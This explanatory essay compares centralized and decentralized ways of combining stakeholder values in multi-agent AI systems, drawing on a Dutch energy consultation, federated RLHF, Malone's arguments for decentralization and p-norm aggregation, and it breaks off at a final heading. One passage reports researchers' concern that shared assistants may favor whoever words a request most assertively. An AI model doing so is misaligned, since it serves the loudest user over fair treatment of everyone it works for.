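# Centralized and Decentralized Ways of Combining Stakeholder Values in Multi-Agent AI Systems

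## What is being combined, and what can be decentralized?

Value aggregation combines the values of several people into something an AI system can use to decide. It comes up whenever one system makes or recommends decisions for many people who want different things. In centralized aggregation, one program receives everyone's values and computes a result. In decentralized aggregation, each person has a program acting for them, called an agent, and the agents work out a result by exchanging messages with their neighbors, with no program that collects everyone's values. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, built a decentralized method and wrote that such approaches allow decisions to be "more participatory, democratic, and self-organizing", citing a management book from 2004. This claim is common, and checking it requires knowing what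 the agents combine and which part of the process is decentralized.

Group chats with an AI assistant are a familiar case. In November 2025, OpenAI began letting people invite up to twenty others into a conversation with its assistant, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) gives the examples of planning a weekend trip and finding a restaurant everyone likes. If one friend wants somewhere cheap, another wants somewhere vegetarian, and a third can't travel far, any restaurant ChatGPT suggests will suit some of them better than others.

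Current models handle such conflicts unevenly. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on instructions from several simulated users at once. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. The researchers had decided in advance that a higher-ranking user's instruction overrides a lower-ranking one's, so the scores measure obedience to that rule rather than skill at finding a fair compromise. They argue that a shared assistant needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts, and that without one a model may favor whoever words a request most assertively.

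### Values, scores and weights

A value, in this literature, is an abstract motivation behind people's opinions and actions, such as safety, privacy or sustainability. Two people who share a value can still disagree about which options serve it and how much it matters compared with other values. A value system records a person's position on both questions. The definition Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use has four parts: a set of values, a set of options, a decision matrix and a weight vector. The decision matrix contains one person's scores for every option under every value. The weight vector assigns each value a number between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1, so a person who gives more weight to safety must give less to at least one other value.

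In their worked example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. The friends agree that power, tradition and safety are the relevant values, and score each option on each value from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The two right-hand columns below add a weighted sum, in which each score is multiplied by the weight of its value.

| Friend | Private car: power, tradition, safety | Car sharing: power, tradition, safety | Weights: power, tradition, safety | Total, private car | Total, car sharing |
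|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

On safety, the private car scores 7, 3, 3 and 1, and the friends weight safety at 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4.

If the friends simply voted, car sharing would win by three to one, but the vote would not show that its three supporters have different reasons. Friend 2 thinks he drives badly and cares mostly about safety. Friend 3 sees no difference in safety between the options and prefers car sharing mainly because of power, a value on which Friend 2 thinks the private car is better. If someone else offered to drive, and Friend 2 raised the private car's safety score from 3 to 5, his total for it would rise to 4.8 and he would switch to the private car. Friend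 3 would prefer car sharing however safe the private car became, because even a safety score of 7, the maximum, would raise its total only to 3.3, against 5.3 for car sharing.

### Why this is not the same as counting votes

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes and preferences, has well-understood methods for merging rankings. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) explains that these methods can fail when applied directly to rankings of values, because people may mean different things by the same value. Two people may both rank security first, but one thinks it means citizens should own guns to protect themselves, while the other thinks it means strict gun control. The merged ranking puts security first, but the merged system also needs a score for gun ownership with respect to security. On a scale from −1 to 1, if one person gives it 1 and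 the other −1, the average is 0. The merged system then treats gun ownership as neutral, a view neither person holds.

Abia and colleagues suggest several ways to handle disagreement about what a value means. The organizers can fix one meaning for each value beforehand and ask people only for their priorities. They can split a contested value in two, for instance into public security and private security. They can leave out of the result any value on which the scores differ too much, or they can accept several agreements instead of one. Fixing the meanings makes people's priorities comparable, but it gives whoever fixes them considerable power over the outcome.

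In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people in a society nearly agree on what their values mean, as the researchers think is true in medicine, and differ mainly in how they weight them. This seems easy to accept for a value like saving travel time, but hard to accept for security. An aggregation method has much more to do when people also disagree about what a value means.

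The number of resulting value systems can also vary. Abia and colleagues define value aggregation as a function that takes in everyone's value systems and returns a single one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues instead look for a way to divide people into groups, each with an "agreement", their term for a shared value system that all members of the group can accept.

### Where the value systems come from

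People don't come to a consultation with their values already set out in a decision matrix. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) use "value inference" for the process of getting from behavior to shared values. It has three steps: identification finds the values relevant to a decision, estimation works out each person's value system, and aggregation combines these systems.

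A Dutch energy consultation illustrates the steps with real data. In April and May 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its citizens what they considered important for future energy policy. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes the consultation, in which 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, including letting the municipality take the lead, having residents generate their own energy, and leaving matters to the market. Of these participants, 876 also explained at least one choice in writing. Researchers identified five values in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

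The explanations were needed because a choice alone is ambiguous. Someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both, or neither. Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of estimating a person's priorities from choices and explanations, and found that the estimates improved when the method dealt explicitly with conflicts between the choices and the explanations. The estimates are still rough. In the value systems from this consultation, each entry of the decision matrix is 1 if the value is relevant to the option for that person and 0 if it isn't. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the three steps leave out the problem of learning from examples how well a given decision serves a given value.

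Errors in the early steps carry through to the end. The 2023 framework by Liscio and colleagues includes an imaginary citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online debate on COVID-19 rules and whose estimated value system turns out to be far from the society's. The list of values may omit something she cares about, or the software may have misinterpreted her behavior. She may also dispute that her values differ from the society's, in which case the aggregation needs to be re-examined. Decentralizing the aggregation could at best help with this last problem, because agents that negotiate faithfully from a wrong estimate of Amber's values will reach an agreement that doesn't reflect what she actually values.

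### Five things that "decentralized" can describe

People use "decentralized" to describe at least five separate features of a system: where the data are stored, who does the computation, who chooses the rule for combining values, how many agreements result, and whether a member may refuse the result. The energy consultation is an example of a central poll. One platform collected the points and explanations, and the outcome was a single set of totals.

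A federated system falls between centralized and decentralized. In federated learning, data stay with their owners, and a server combines only the updates or scores the owners send. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used this arrangement in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* to train a language model on the opinions of many countries, with each country as one group. The server sends the model's answers to every group, and each group scores them with a small local program that predicts its members' preferences. This program comes from the same team's earlier *PluralLLM* (2025). The server then merges the scores into one number and uses it to adjust the model.

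In the peer-to-peer system by Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, each agent starts from the value system of the person it represents and moves step by step toward its neighbors' positions, while its original values pull it back. It drops any neighbor whose position is further away than a set distance, called the confidence bound.

| | Energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân | Federated system of Srewa and colleagues | Peer-to-peer system of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues |
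|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data lie | On one platform | With each group | With each agent |
| Who computes | The organizers | The groups score, a server combines | The agents |
| Who chooses the rule | The organizers, though 45 citizens helped develop the options | The researchers | The researchers |
| How many agreements | One set of totals | One model | One or several |
| Whether a member may refuse | Only by not taking part | No provision for it | Yes, by staying outside the bound |

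The three systems differ least in the row on rules, though that row may matter most to the people concerned. Suppose three groups in the federated system score one answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another answer at 0.5 each. A server that averages the scores prefers the first answer, by 0.6 to 0.5, while one that goes by the least satisfied group prefers the second, by 0.5 to 0.1. The data stays within the groups in either case, but whoever picks the rule decides how much the unhappy group counts. Srewa and colleagues likewise say that the choice of rule in their own system settles whose preferences get priority. Each group is a whole country whose scores already blend the opinions of everyone in it, so "local" here does not mean that each person keeps their own data.

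The number of agreements also doesn't depend on whether the computation is centralized. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used a single central program to sort 388 Swiss rail travelers into three groups by the routes they preferred. About 262 cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Using three value systems instead of one modestly increased the share of an average traveler's choices that the model matched, from 80.7% to 84.5%. A decentralized method can also produce a single agreement. When Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set the confidence bounds as wide as possible on the Dutch data, their decentralized method produced one agreement for all 876 people, compared with 45 groups under the tightest bounds.

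The ability to refuse can also be decentralized separately from data and computing. A ChatGPT group chat centralizes both, but anyone can decline the invitation or leave, and members can write instructions for how the assistant should respond in their chat. In those two respects, it gives its users more control than the federated system gives a country. In the peer-to-peer system, an agent can refuse and end up in a group of one, but this right is limited because a resident whose agent joins no agreement still lives under whatever energy policy the municipality adopts.

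The peer-to-peer experiments were also less decentralized than the method's design. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues obtained the 876 value systems as a finished dataset from the earlier researchers. They derived the confidence bounds from the distances between all pairs of participants, which requires access to everyone's values at once, and they let every agent reach every other agent at each step. These simplifications are reasonable for a first test, and the method allows other choices. But they mean that the residents participated only in 2020, on a central platform, and that the agents later reached agreements within limits no resident had chosen.

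## Where does the case for decentralized decisions come from?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call it "known" that decentralized approaches are more participatory, democratic and self-organizing. The only work they cite for this is *The Future of Work* by Thomas Malone, a professor of management at MIT, in an edition from a publisher of business book summaries. The book is about how companies divide up authority, but it does contain a substantive argument, and each of its premises is worth checking.

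### What Malone means by the word

In *How Is the Internet Changing the Way We Work?*, Malone (2014) defines decentralization as any arrangement in which people take part in "the decisions that matter to them", which makes it roughly another word for freedom. Business people usually take the term to mean giving more power to lower-level managers, a definition Malone considers too limited.

Malone then ranks organizations by how much of this freedom they allow. Traditional armies are at the centralized end. Loose hierarchies, such as consulting firms, come next. They still have bosses, but the consultants on a project make nearly all the decisions about running it. Democracies allow more freedom, as in Malone's example of Mondragon, a Spanish cooperative whose workers own the company, elect the equivalent of its board and vote on other key issues. Markets are at the decentralized end, because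 nobody in a market is bound by a deal they haven't agreed to.

Decentralized decisions are trivially more participatory under this definition, because it defines decentralization as participation. It gives no reason to expect more participation from a system that is decentralized in some other sense, such as one where software agents compute a result by exchanging messages. "Democratic" fits less well than "participatory", because democracies are only partway along Malone's scale, and the most decentralized arrangement is a market, where people bargain instead of voting. The peer-to-peer method, in which an agent can stay out of any agreement, resembles a market more than an election.

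Malone also considers it a step toward democracy when a manager polls employees about key decisions, even though the manager collects all the answers. By that standard, the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân was already fairly decentralized, although it ran on a single platform.

### From cheap communication to freedom

The argument that decentralization should spread starts from the cost of communication. Malone (2004) uses history to make this argument in *The Future of Work*. When people could only talk face to face, they lived in small, egalitarian bands. Writing made it possible to govern at a distance, and kingdoms grew. The printing press then let ordinary people learn about politics, and democracies followed. Businesses went through the same stages faster, from family firms to corporations built on the telegraph and telephone, and now toward networks of people connected by e-mail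 and the internet.

Cheap communication gives many more people the information they need to decide for themselves. Malone argues that people who make their own decisions often work harder and show more dedication and creativity than people who follow orders. A large company can therefore keep the advantages of size and gain the flexibility of a small one. As more of the economy comes to depend on knowledge and innovation, these benefits matter in more places, and loose hierarchies, democracies and markets spread. Malone's favorite example was AES, an electric power producer. In *The Decentralization Imperative*, a 2003 interview with Guizzo, he explained that junior employees there could make multimillion-dollar decisions partly because they had the information and could easily ask colleagues for advice.

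Malone makes an exception for work in which economies of scale matter most, such as some kinds of semiconductor manufacturing. He expects cheaper communication to make such work more centralized.

The historical part of the argument is its weakest. Spinuzzi's (2006) review of the book, *Reading :: The Future of Work*, objects that Malone singles out communication costs as the main cause without making a strong case for it, and moves too easily from political systems to firms. Malone concedes that many other factors were involved, and they had more than three centuries to act between Gutenberg's press and the American Revolution. The step from states to firms is also doubtful, because a company's owners can usually take back the authority they have delegated more easily than a democratic government can take back the vote.

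### Why cheaper communication can also centralize

In Malone's history, falling communication costs first created kings and corporations, and later undermined them. Wyner and Malone (1996), in *Cowboys or Commanders*, had already built a small mathematical model to explain how one cause could have both effects. They compare three kinds of decision makers. Independent local decision makers use only what they know. A central decision maker collects information from everywhere. Connected local decision makers decide for themselves but also receive information from elsewhere.

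The profit from a decision under any of these arrangements is

*P = Uv − Lc + R*

Here *v* is the potential value of information from elsewhere, and *U* is the share of that value the arrangement captures. The cost of one unit of communication is *c*, and *L* is how many units the arrangement needs. *R* covers everything else, including how motivated people are. Independent decision makers neither send nor receive information, so their *U* and *L* are 0. Setting their *R* to 0 as well makes them the baseline. The other two arrangements capture the full value of remote information (*U* = 1). Connected local decision makers need more communication than a center does, because the information has to reach all of them.

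To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose remote information is worth 10, a center needs 1 unit of communication, and connected local decision makers need 4. Lost motivation under central control reduces value by 3 (*R* = −3), while the connected local arrangement has no such loss (*R* = 0).

| Cost of one unit of communication | Independent local | Central | Connected local |
|---|---|---|---|
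| 8 | **0** | −1 | −22 |
| 4 | 0 | **3** | −6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 | **8** |

As communication gets cheaper, the best arrangement shifts from independent decision makers to a central one, and then to local decision makers who are connected to each other. Malone's *Is Empowerment Just a Fad?* (1997) presented the same three stages to managers, using the history of retailing as the example.

The last two arrangements both capture the full value of remote information, so that value doesn't affect the comparison between them. Connected local decisions are better only if their advantage in *R* exceeds the cost of the extra communication. If central control didn't reduce motivation, centralized decisions would be better whenever communication had any cost. Low communication costs therefore make decentralization practical, but they aren't a reason to prefer it. Wyner and Malone suggest two possible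 reasons. People may be more committed and creative when they have autonomy, and they may know things that are hard to communicate, such as what their customers want. Where neither applies, as perhaps with the young workers in the Mrs. Fields stores, decentralizing some decisions may never be worthwhile.

Wyner and Malone had little evidence for the model and acknowledged that it hadn't been extensively tested. They pointed to Wal-Mart, which first centralized decisions that local shops used to make, and later let store managers set prices for some 500 to 600 items according to local competition. They also cited a survey of 273 large firms, in which firms that invested more in information technology tended to have more decentralized decision making. That correlation fits the model but doesn't show that the technology caused the decentralization.

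### Five people and a symbol puzzle

Harold Leavitt measured both sides of this trade-off in an experiment years before he and Thomas Whisler predicted, in 1958, that information technology would centralize organizations. For *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), he divided 100 MIT undergraduates into twenty groups of five. Group members sat around a table, separated by partitions, and could communicate only by passing written notes through slots. In each puzzle, every member received a card with five symbols, only one of which appeared on all five cards, and the group finished when all members had signaled an answer. Each group solved fifteen puzzles.

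Leavitt created four networks by blocking some of the slots. In the circle, everyone could write to two neighbors. The chain was a line of five people. In the Y, three branches met at one person, and one branch had two people while the others had one each. In the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth at the center. Five groups worked in each network.

| Average over five groups | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
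|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct puzzle (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct puzzle | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 puzzles | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last 8 puzzles | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0 to 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The wheel network was more efficient, but people enjoyed working in the circle more. Some of the differences are uncertain. Solving times varied so much that Leavitt didn't think he had really tested speed, although the gap between the fastest circle and wheel puzzles was statistically significant. One group inflated the wheel's error count because its central member at first mistook incoming information for answers. But every wheel group solved at least one puzzle in eight messages, the fewest possible for five people in any network, while no circle group used fewer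 than sixteen.

Enjoyment differed greatly between positions in the wheel. The people at the center rated their job at 97 on average, above the average for any position in the circle, while the four outer positions averaged between 20 and 42.5. Leavitt attributed this to independence, because people at the edge of a network depend on someone else for the answer and have little to do but wait for it. The circle had a higher overall average because it left nobody at the edge. These results support Malone's premise that people like having a part in decisions.

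The networks also differed in how their members responded to a good idea. Only six symbols existed, so a member could save time by writing down the one missing from the card instead of the five on it. In two circle groups, someone thought of this and all five members adopted it. In twelve of the chain, Y and wheel groups, at least one person used the shortcut, but all five members used it in only two of those twelve, and at least one wheel member who proposed it was ordered not to use it. This fits Malone's link between freedom and innovation, though two circle groups are a very small sample.

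Wheel groups, however, were better at organizing themselves. They usually settled into a stable routine by the fourth or fifth puzzle. Circle groups never did, and most of their members told Leavitt afterward that the group needed better planning. Circle members enjoyed their own jobs more than wheel members did but rated their groups lower.

The experiment also provides little evidence about combining values, because everyone in a group wanted the same thing and each puzzle had one right answer, so nobody had to give up anything they cared about for the group to succeed.

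### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

An older argument for decentralization doesn't depend on enjoyment. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that a planner can't simply calculate how to run an economy, because no single mind ever has all the data. People's knowledge of their circumstances, including what they want, is scattered among them in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. The problem, as Hayek puts it, is how to use resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Prices help to solve this problem by passing on information about supply and demand without anyone having to collect it.

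Hayek was answering the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who thought a socialist planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. The board would need to see only shortages and surpluses, not everything each person knows. In a later reply to Hayek, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued that modern computers could gather and process the information that planning requires. This is a good answer for information that people can write down or that shows up in stock records, but it works less well for things people know only on the spot or learn about themselves only when they have to choose.

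Hayek's phrase about "relative importance" comes close to describing a weight vector, but Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues start from weight vectors that other researchers had already estimated, so the scattered knowledge had already become data. Each of the 876 Dutch value systems consists of 30 scores and 5 weights, so the whole municipality's sample comes to 30,660 numbers, which a laptop can easily hold. If Hayek is right, knowledge is lost earlier, when someone turns a resident's choices and comments into those 35 numbers. Letting residents inspect and correct their own value systems would respond to his argument better than spreading the later computation over many agents.

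Lange's reply also applies to the federated system of Srewa and colleagues. The server uses the groups' scores to track how people react to each answer, much as the planning board would watch shortages, and it doesn't receive the opinions behind those reactions. Dispersed knowledge is therefore a reason to ask people repeatedly, which a central program can also do.

### Which premises carry over to combining values

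Communication is easy for software agents too, but that also helps a center. Leavitt showed that *n* people need at least 2(*n* − 1) messages to gather their information in one place and send everyone the answer. For 876 agents, with one acting as the center, that is 1,750 messages. The experiments of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, where every agent could reach every other, involved comparing 383,250 pairs of agents at every step. Sparser networks would need fewer comparisons, and computers can manage either number. When communication is this easy, the result of Wyner and Malone's model depends on *R*, that is, on whether local decisions bring some benefit other than better information.

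The main such benefit in Malone's argument was motivation, which doesn't automatically carry over to software agents. An agent doesn't become more dedicated or creative by updating its own numbers, and the resident it represents may not notice the update. The premise could apply if residents took part themselves, for instance by deciding how far their agents may concede or by reviewing a proposed agreement. Finding out whether people take up such opportunities requires field evidence.

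Malone's early work treats people and computers alike, and it shows which benefits of decentralization carry over from one to the other. In *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986), a task goes to a "processor", which may be a person or a machine, and organizations differ in their production costs, coordination costs and vulnerability to failures. A breakdown in a factory that makes only Chevrolets doesn't directly stop General Motors from making Cadillacs. Similarly, a network of agents might keep working after one of them fails, while a system with a single server stops when the server does. This robustness is a good reason to decentralize a computation, but it doesn't give anyone more say in the result.

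Local authority mostly fails to carry over to shared decisions. For Wyner and Malone, a decision is decentralized if it is made where someone carries out the action, as when a store manager sets prices in their own store. A resident of Súdwest-Fryslân can't set the municipality's energy policy this way, because there is only one policy and it applies to everyone. Such decisions leave little room for the market end of Malone's scale, where people make their own deals, so they require a vote or some other procedure that binds people who disagree.

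Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas if people with similar values live near each other. That would bring policies closer to residents' values, although the municipality would still choose the policies. They also propose designing marketing or electoral campaigns aimed at each group. A campaign manager could find the groups very useful without giving any resident a larger part in a decision.

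## How does a central aggregator combine value systems?

A municipality with one energy policy needs a single value system to judge it by, and a central program can compute this from the residents' individual value systems. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extended the method and applied it to an energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân.

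The program looks for the shared value system that is closest to everyone's. There are many ways to add up the distances between one shared system and hundreds of individual ones, so whoever runs the program has to choose a method.

### Measuring the distance to everyone

The method assumes that everybody uses the same list of values and the same list of options. That leaves people's interpretations of the values (their decision matrices) and their priorities (weights or a ranking). The program merges the interpretations first and then the priorities, using the same formula each time:

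*Uₚ = (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Tᵢⱼ − Sⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)*

Here *Tᵢⱼ* is the number in position *j* of person *i*'s matrix or list, *Sⱼ* is the shared number for that position, and *wᵢ* is person *i*'s influence. The program searches for the shared numbers that minimize *Uₚ*.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* the ethical principle. At *p* = 1, the formula adds up the plain distances. They call this case utilitarian because it minimizes the group's total disagreement with the result. Larger values of *p* give more weight to large distances. At *p* = infinity, which they call the egalitarian case, only the largest distance counts.

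The four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing scored the private car's safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1. If they have equal influence, the best shared score depends on *p* as follows.

| Shared score | Distance from each friend's score | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (best at *p* = 1) | 4, 0, 0, 2 | **6** | 20 | 4 |
| 3.5 (best at *p* = 2) | 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 7 | **19** | 3.5 |
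| 4 (best at *p* = infinity) | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 8 | 20 | **3** |

These are the median, the mean, and the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores. Most of the change happens at low values of *p*, and the best shared score is already 3.87 at *p* = 3.

The influence weights also matter most when *p* is low. Suppose Friend 1, who scored the car's safety at 7, counts four times as much as each of the others. At *p* = 1, the shared score rises from 3 to 7 because Friend 1 now has more than half the total influence. At *p* = 2, it rises to 5. At *p* = infinity, it stays at 4 because the formula no longer includes the weights.

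Merging the friends' complete value systems shows how this can affect a decision. At *p* = 2, car sharing gets a weighted total of about 4.3 and the private car about 3.5, which agrees with the three-to-one vote. At *p* = infinity, the two options tie. Friends 1 and 4 hold opposite views on everything, so each option has both a 1 and a 7 under every value, and every shared score is 4. Friends 2 and 3 have no effect on these scores.

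### Energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân

People made several choices that shaped the result before any program merged the residents' values. Four annotators read the 3,229 written explanations and settled on a list of 18 values, and Liscio and colleagues kept the five that came up at least 250 times. Their estimation method also starts with the same guess for every resident, which treats cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies. Until the method revises that guess using a resident's explanations, no value can score higher than cost-effectiveness, however the resident divides the 100 points.

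Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregated 795 of the resulting value systems. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues later used 876 to compare their decentralized method with this centralized one. Each value system had a ranking of the five values and a matrix of zeros and ones. All residents had equal influence. The shared rankings are below, on a scale from 1 (highest) to 5 (lowest).

| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
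|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature rank highest at every setting except the last, where all five values tie in the middle. This tie follows from the formula, because the midpoint between first and last place is third. Cost-effectiveness may lead partly because of the initial guess.

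In the shared decision matrix at *p* = 2, each entry is the share of residents who considered a value relevant to a policy. The highest shares are 45.2% for leadership as a reason to let the municipality take charge, 39.6% for self-determination as a reason for residents to generate their own energy, and 34.9% for nature as a reason to concentrate large-scale generation in a few places. At *p* = 1 each entry is the median, which is always 0 because no share reaches half. At *p* = infinity an entry is 0.5 if at least one resident had a 1 and at least one had a 0, whether one resident or 794 had the 1. Every combination of value and policy met this condition, so every entry is 0.5.

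Neither matrix can help choose a policy, because when every entry is the same, every policy gets the same score, whatever the priorities are. Yet the residents did prefer some policies to others. They gave an average of 29 points to letting the municipality take the lead and fewer than 5 to becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands.

Part of the problem comes from the data. Each entry depends largely on whether a resident mentioned the value in writing, so many of the zeros probably mark values that residents didn't mention rather than ones they judged irrelevant. Graded scores would make a uniform matrix less likely, but the friends' example shows that one can still occur when two people disagree about everything.

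In the energy data, moving from *p* = 1 to the egalitarian setting, *p* = infinity, reduces the largest distance between a resident's matrix entry and the shared one from 1 to 0.5. But it raises the average distance from less than 0.1 to 0.5. Everyone ends up equally far from the shared matrix, mostly because the method has moved it away from people who were close to it. The trade-off is milder in the rankings, where the largest distance falls from 3 places to 2 and the average distance rises by up to 8%.

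### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

The second data set comes from the European Values Study, a large survey of Europeans' beliefs. Each value system belongs to a country instead of a person. Lera-Leri and colleagues used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples. A country's weight for religiosity is the share of its respondents who said religion was important in their lives, and the remainder is its weight for permissiveness. Each action has separate scores for religious and non-religious respondents, based on their answers and ranging from −1 to 1. In Georgia, for example, religiosity has a weight of 0.94 and religious respondents rate divorce at −0.50, while in Denmark the figures are 0.24 and 0.53.

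This is a crude way to measure priorities, since the question about religion doesn't mention permissiveness. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they meant to illustrate the method with a simplified example, not to offer realistic findings about Europe. The example clearly shows how much the settings matter. They aggregated the countries once with equal influence and once in proportion to population. The table gives the shared weight for religiosity, and a weight above 0.5 puts religiosity ahead of permissiveness.

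| *p* | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries have equal influence, religiosity ranks above permissiveness at every value of *p* tested. Weighting countries by population reverses the order at *p* = 1, because large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain lean toward permissiveness. The reversal is slight at *p* = 2 and gone by *p* = 3. The weights also affect the shared system's score for parenthood by same-sex couples with respect to religiosity, which at *p* = 1 is −0.288 with equal weights and 0.007 with population weights.

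Religiosity's narrow lead at *p* = 1 with equal influence depends on which of several equally good solutions the software happened to return. In the 2022 country figures, exactly 17 countries lean each way, and any shared weight between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 gives the same total distance. A weight of 0.49, which would put permissiveness first, therefore fits the data just as well as the 0.504 that the software returned.

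At *p* = infinity, the weight of 0.58 depends on only two countries, Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22). The other 32 could take any values between those two without changing it. This setting minimizes the single largest distance in the whole matrix, which fixes only the most disputed entry and can leave the others free to vary within limits. That may be why the papers from 2022 and 2024 report the same score, −0.077, for the most disputed entry (non-religious respondents on same-sex parenthood) but different scores, 0.234 and 0.159, for non-religious respondents on divorce. For any *p* between 1 and infinity, the formula has exactly one answer.

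The two columns of the table use the same European values and differ only in whether Iceland counts as much as Germany. Either choice is defensible, because equal weights treat countries as equals and population weights treat people as equals. But whoever chooses the weights can decide which value Europe officially puts first, and whoever sets *p* decides whether the weights matter. An organizer who picks a high *p* to protect minorities also largely cancels the weights, perhaps without noticing.

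As in the federated system, this power comes from the settings, regardless of where the computation happens. The formula can't establish whether anyone has a legitimate right to that power.

### Advice on choosing *p*

Lera-Leri and colleagues give decision-makers a procedure for understanding their options. They compute the shared value system for many values of *p* and plot how far each one is from the results at *p* = 1 and *p* = infinity. The two distances are equal at the transition point, where the results go from leaning utilitarian to leaning egalitarian as *p* increases. Raising *p* beyond a higher value, called the limit point, hardly changes the result.

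The transition and limit points depend on the data. For the energy consultation, the transition point was near 3, and the limit point was 13 for the rankings and 15 for the matrices. For the European data, the transition point was between 2 and 3, and the limit point was 6 for the priorities and 7 for the interpretations. The same *p* can also have different effects on the two steps of a single aggregation. In the 2022 study, with countries weighted by population, *p* = 2.5 was egalitarian for interpretations but slightly utilitarian for priorities. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise choosing a *p* that is either utilitarian for both steps or egalitarian for both, and checking how much the average distance rises as the maximum falls.

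This advice is useful to decision-makers who already know whether they want a more egalitarian or a more utilitarian result. It keeps them from announcing an egalitarian procedure and then picking a setting that behaves like a utilitarian one. It is much less help in choosing between the two, and leaves that final judgment to them.

Abia and colleagues go further and match settings to situations, mainly using the example of participatory budgeting, in which citizens decide how to spend part of a public budget. They recommend *p* = 1 when people's views are fairly similar, and *p* = infinity when a minority needs protection, as when a few residents need ramps in place of stairs. Intermediate settings suit uneven participation. If wealthy residents take part more often, *p* = 1 would overrepresent them and *p* = infinity might overcorrect, so a value in between should roughly balance the two.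 Abia and colleagues admit that finding this value isn't straightforward when participation also varies with age and other characteristics.

In another example, they suggest that an organizer might choose *p* = 1 to underrepresent a small group whose only goal is to undermine the process. But the formula can treat that group exactly like the residents who need ramps, since both are far from everyone else. Someone has to decide which outliers deserve protection before choosing *p*, and that judgment needs information that isn't in the value systems.

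For the same reason, calling *p* = infinity "egalitarian" gives it too much credit. Lera-Leri and colleagues connect this setting to the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a just society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. But the formula measures distance between opinions, so it gives no special protection to a poor resident with ordinary opinions, and a person with unusual opinions may be well off. Abia and colleagues also object that Lera-Leri and colleagues didn't study the formal properties of their method, such as which fairness conditions it always meets. The 2024 paper cites earlier work that proves some of these properties for the underlying distance functions, but Abia and colleagues reply that those results cover only special cases of combining value systems.

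Another response is to put off choosing a principle. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) deals with AI systems that learn policies, or rules for acting, by trial and error, and that affect several groups of people differently. The best policy can depend heavily on the principle used to combine the groups' interests. The paper's algorithms produce a small portfolio of policies so that, for every principle from utilitarian to egalitarian, at least one policy is close to the best available. Officials still have to choose, but comparing a handful of concrete policies is probably easier than debating which value of *p* to use.

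### Letting the agents choose the principle

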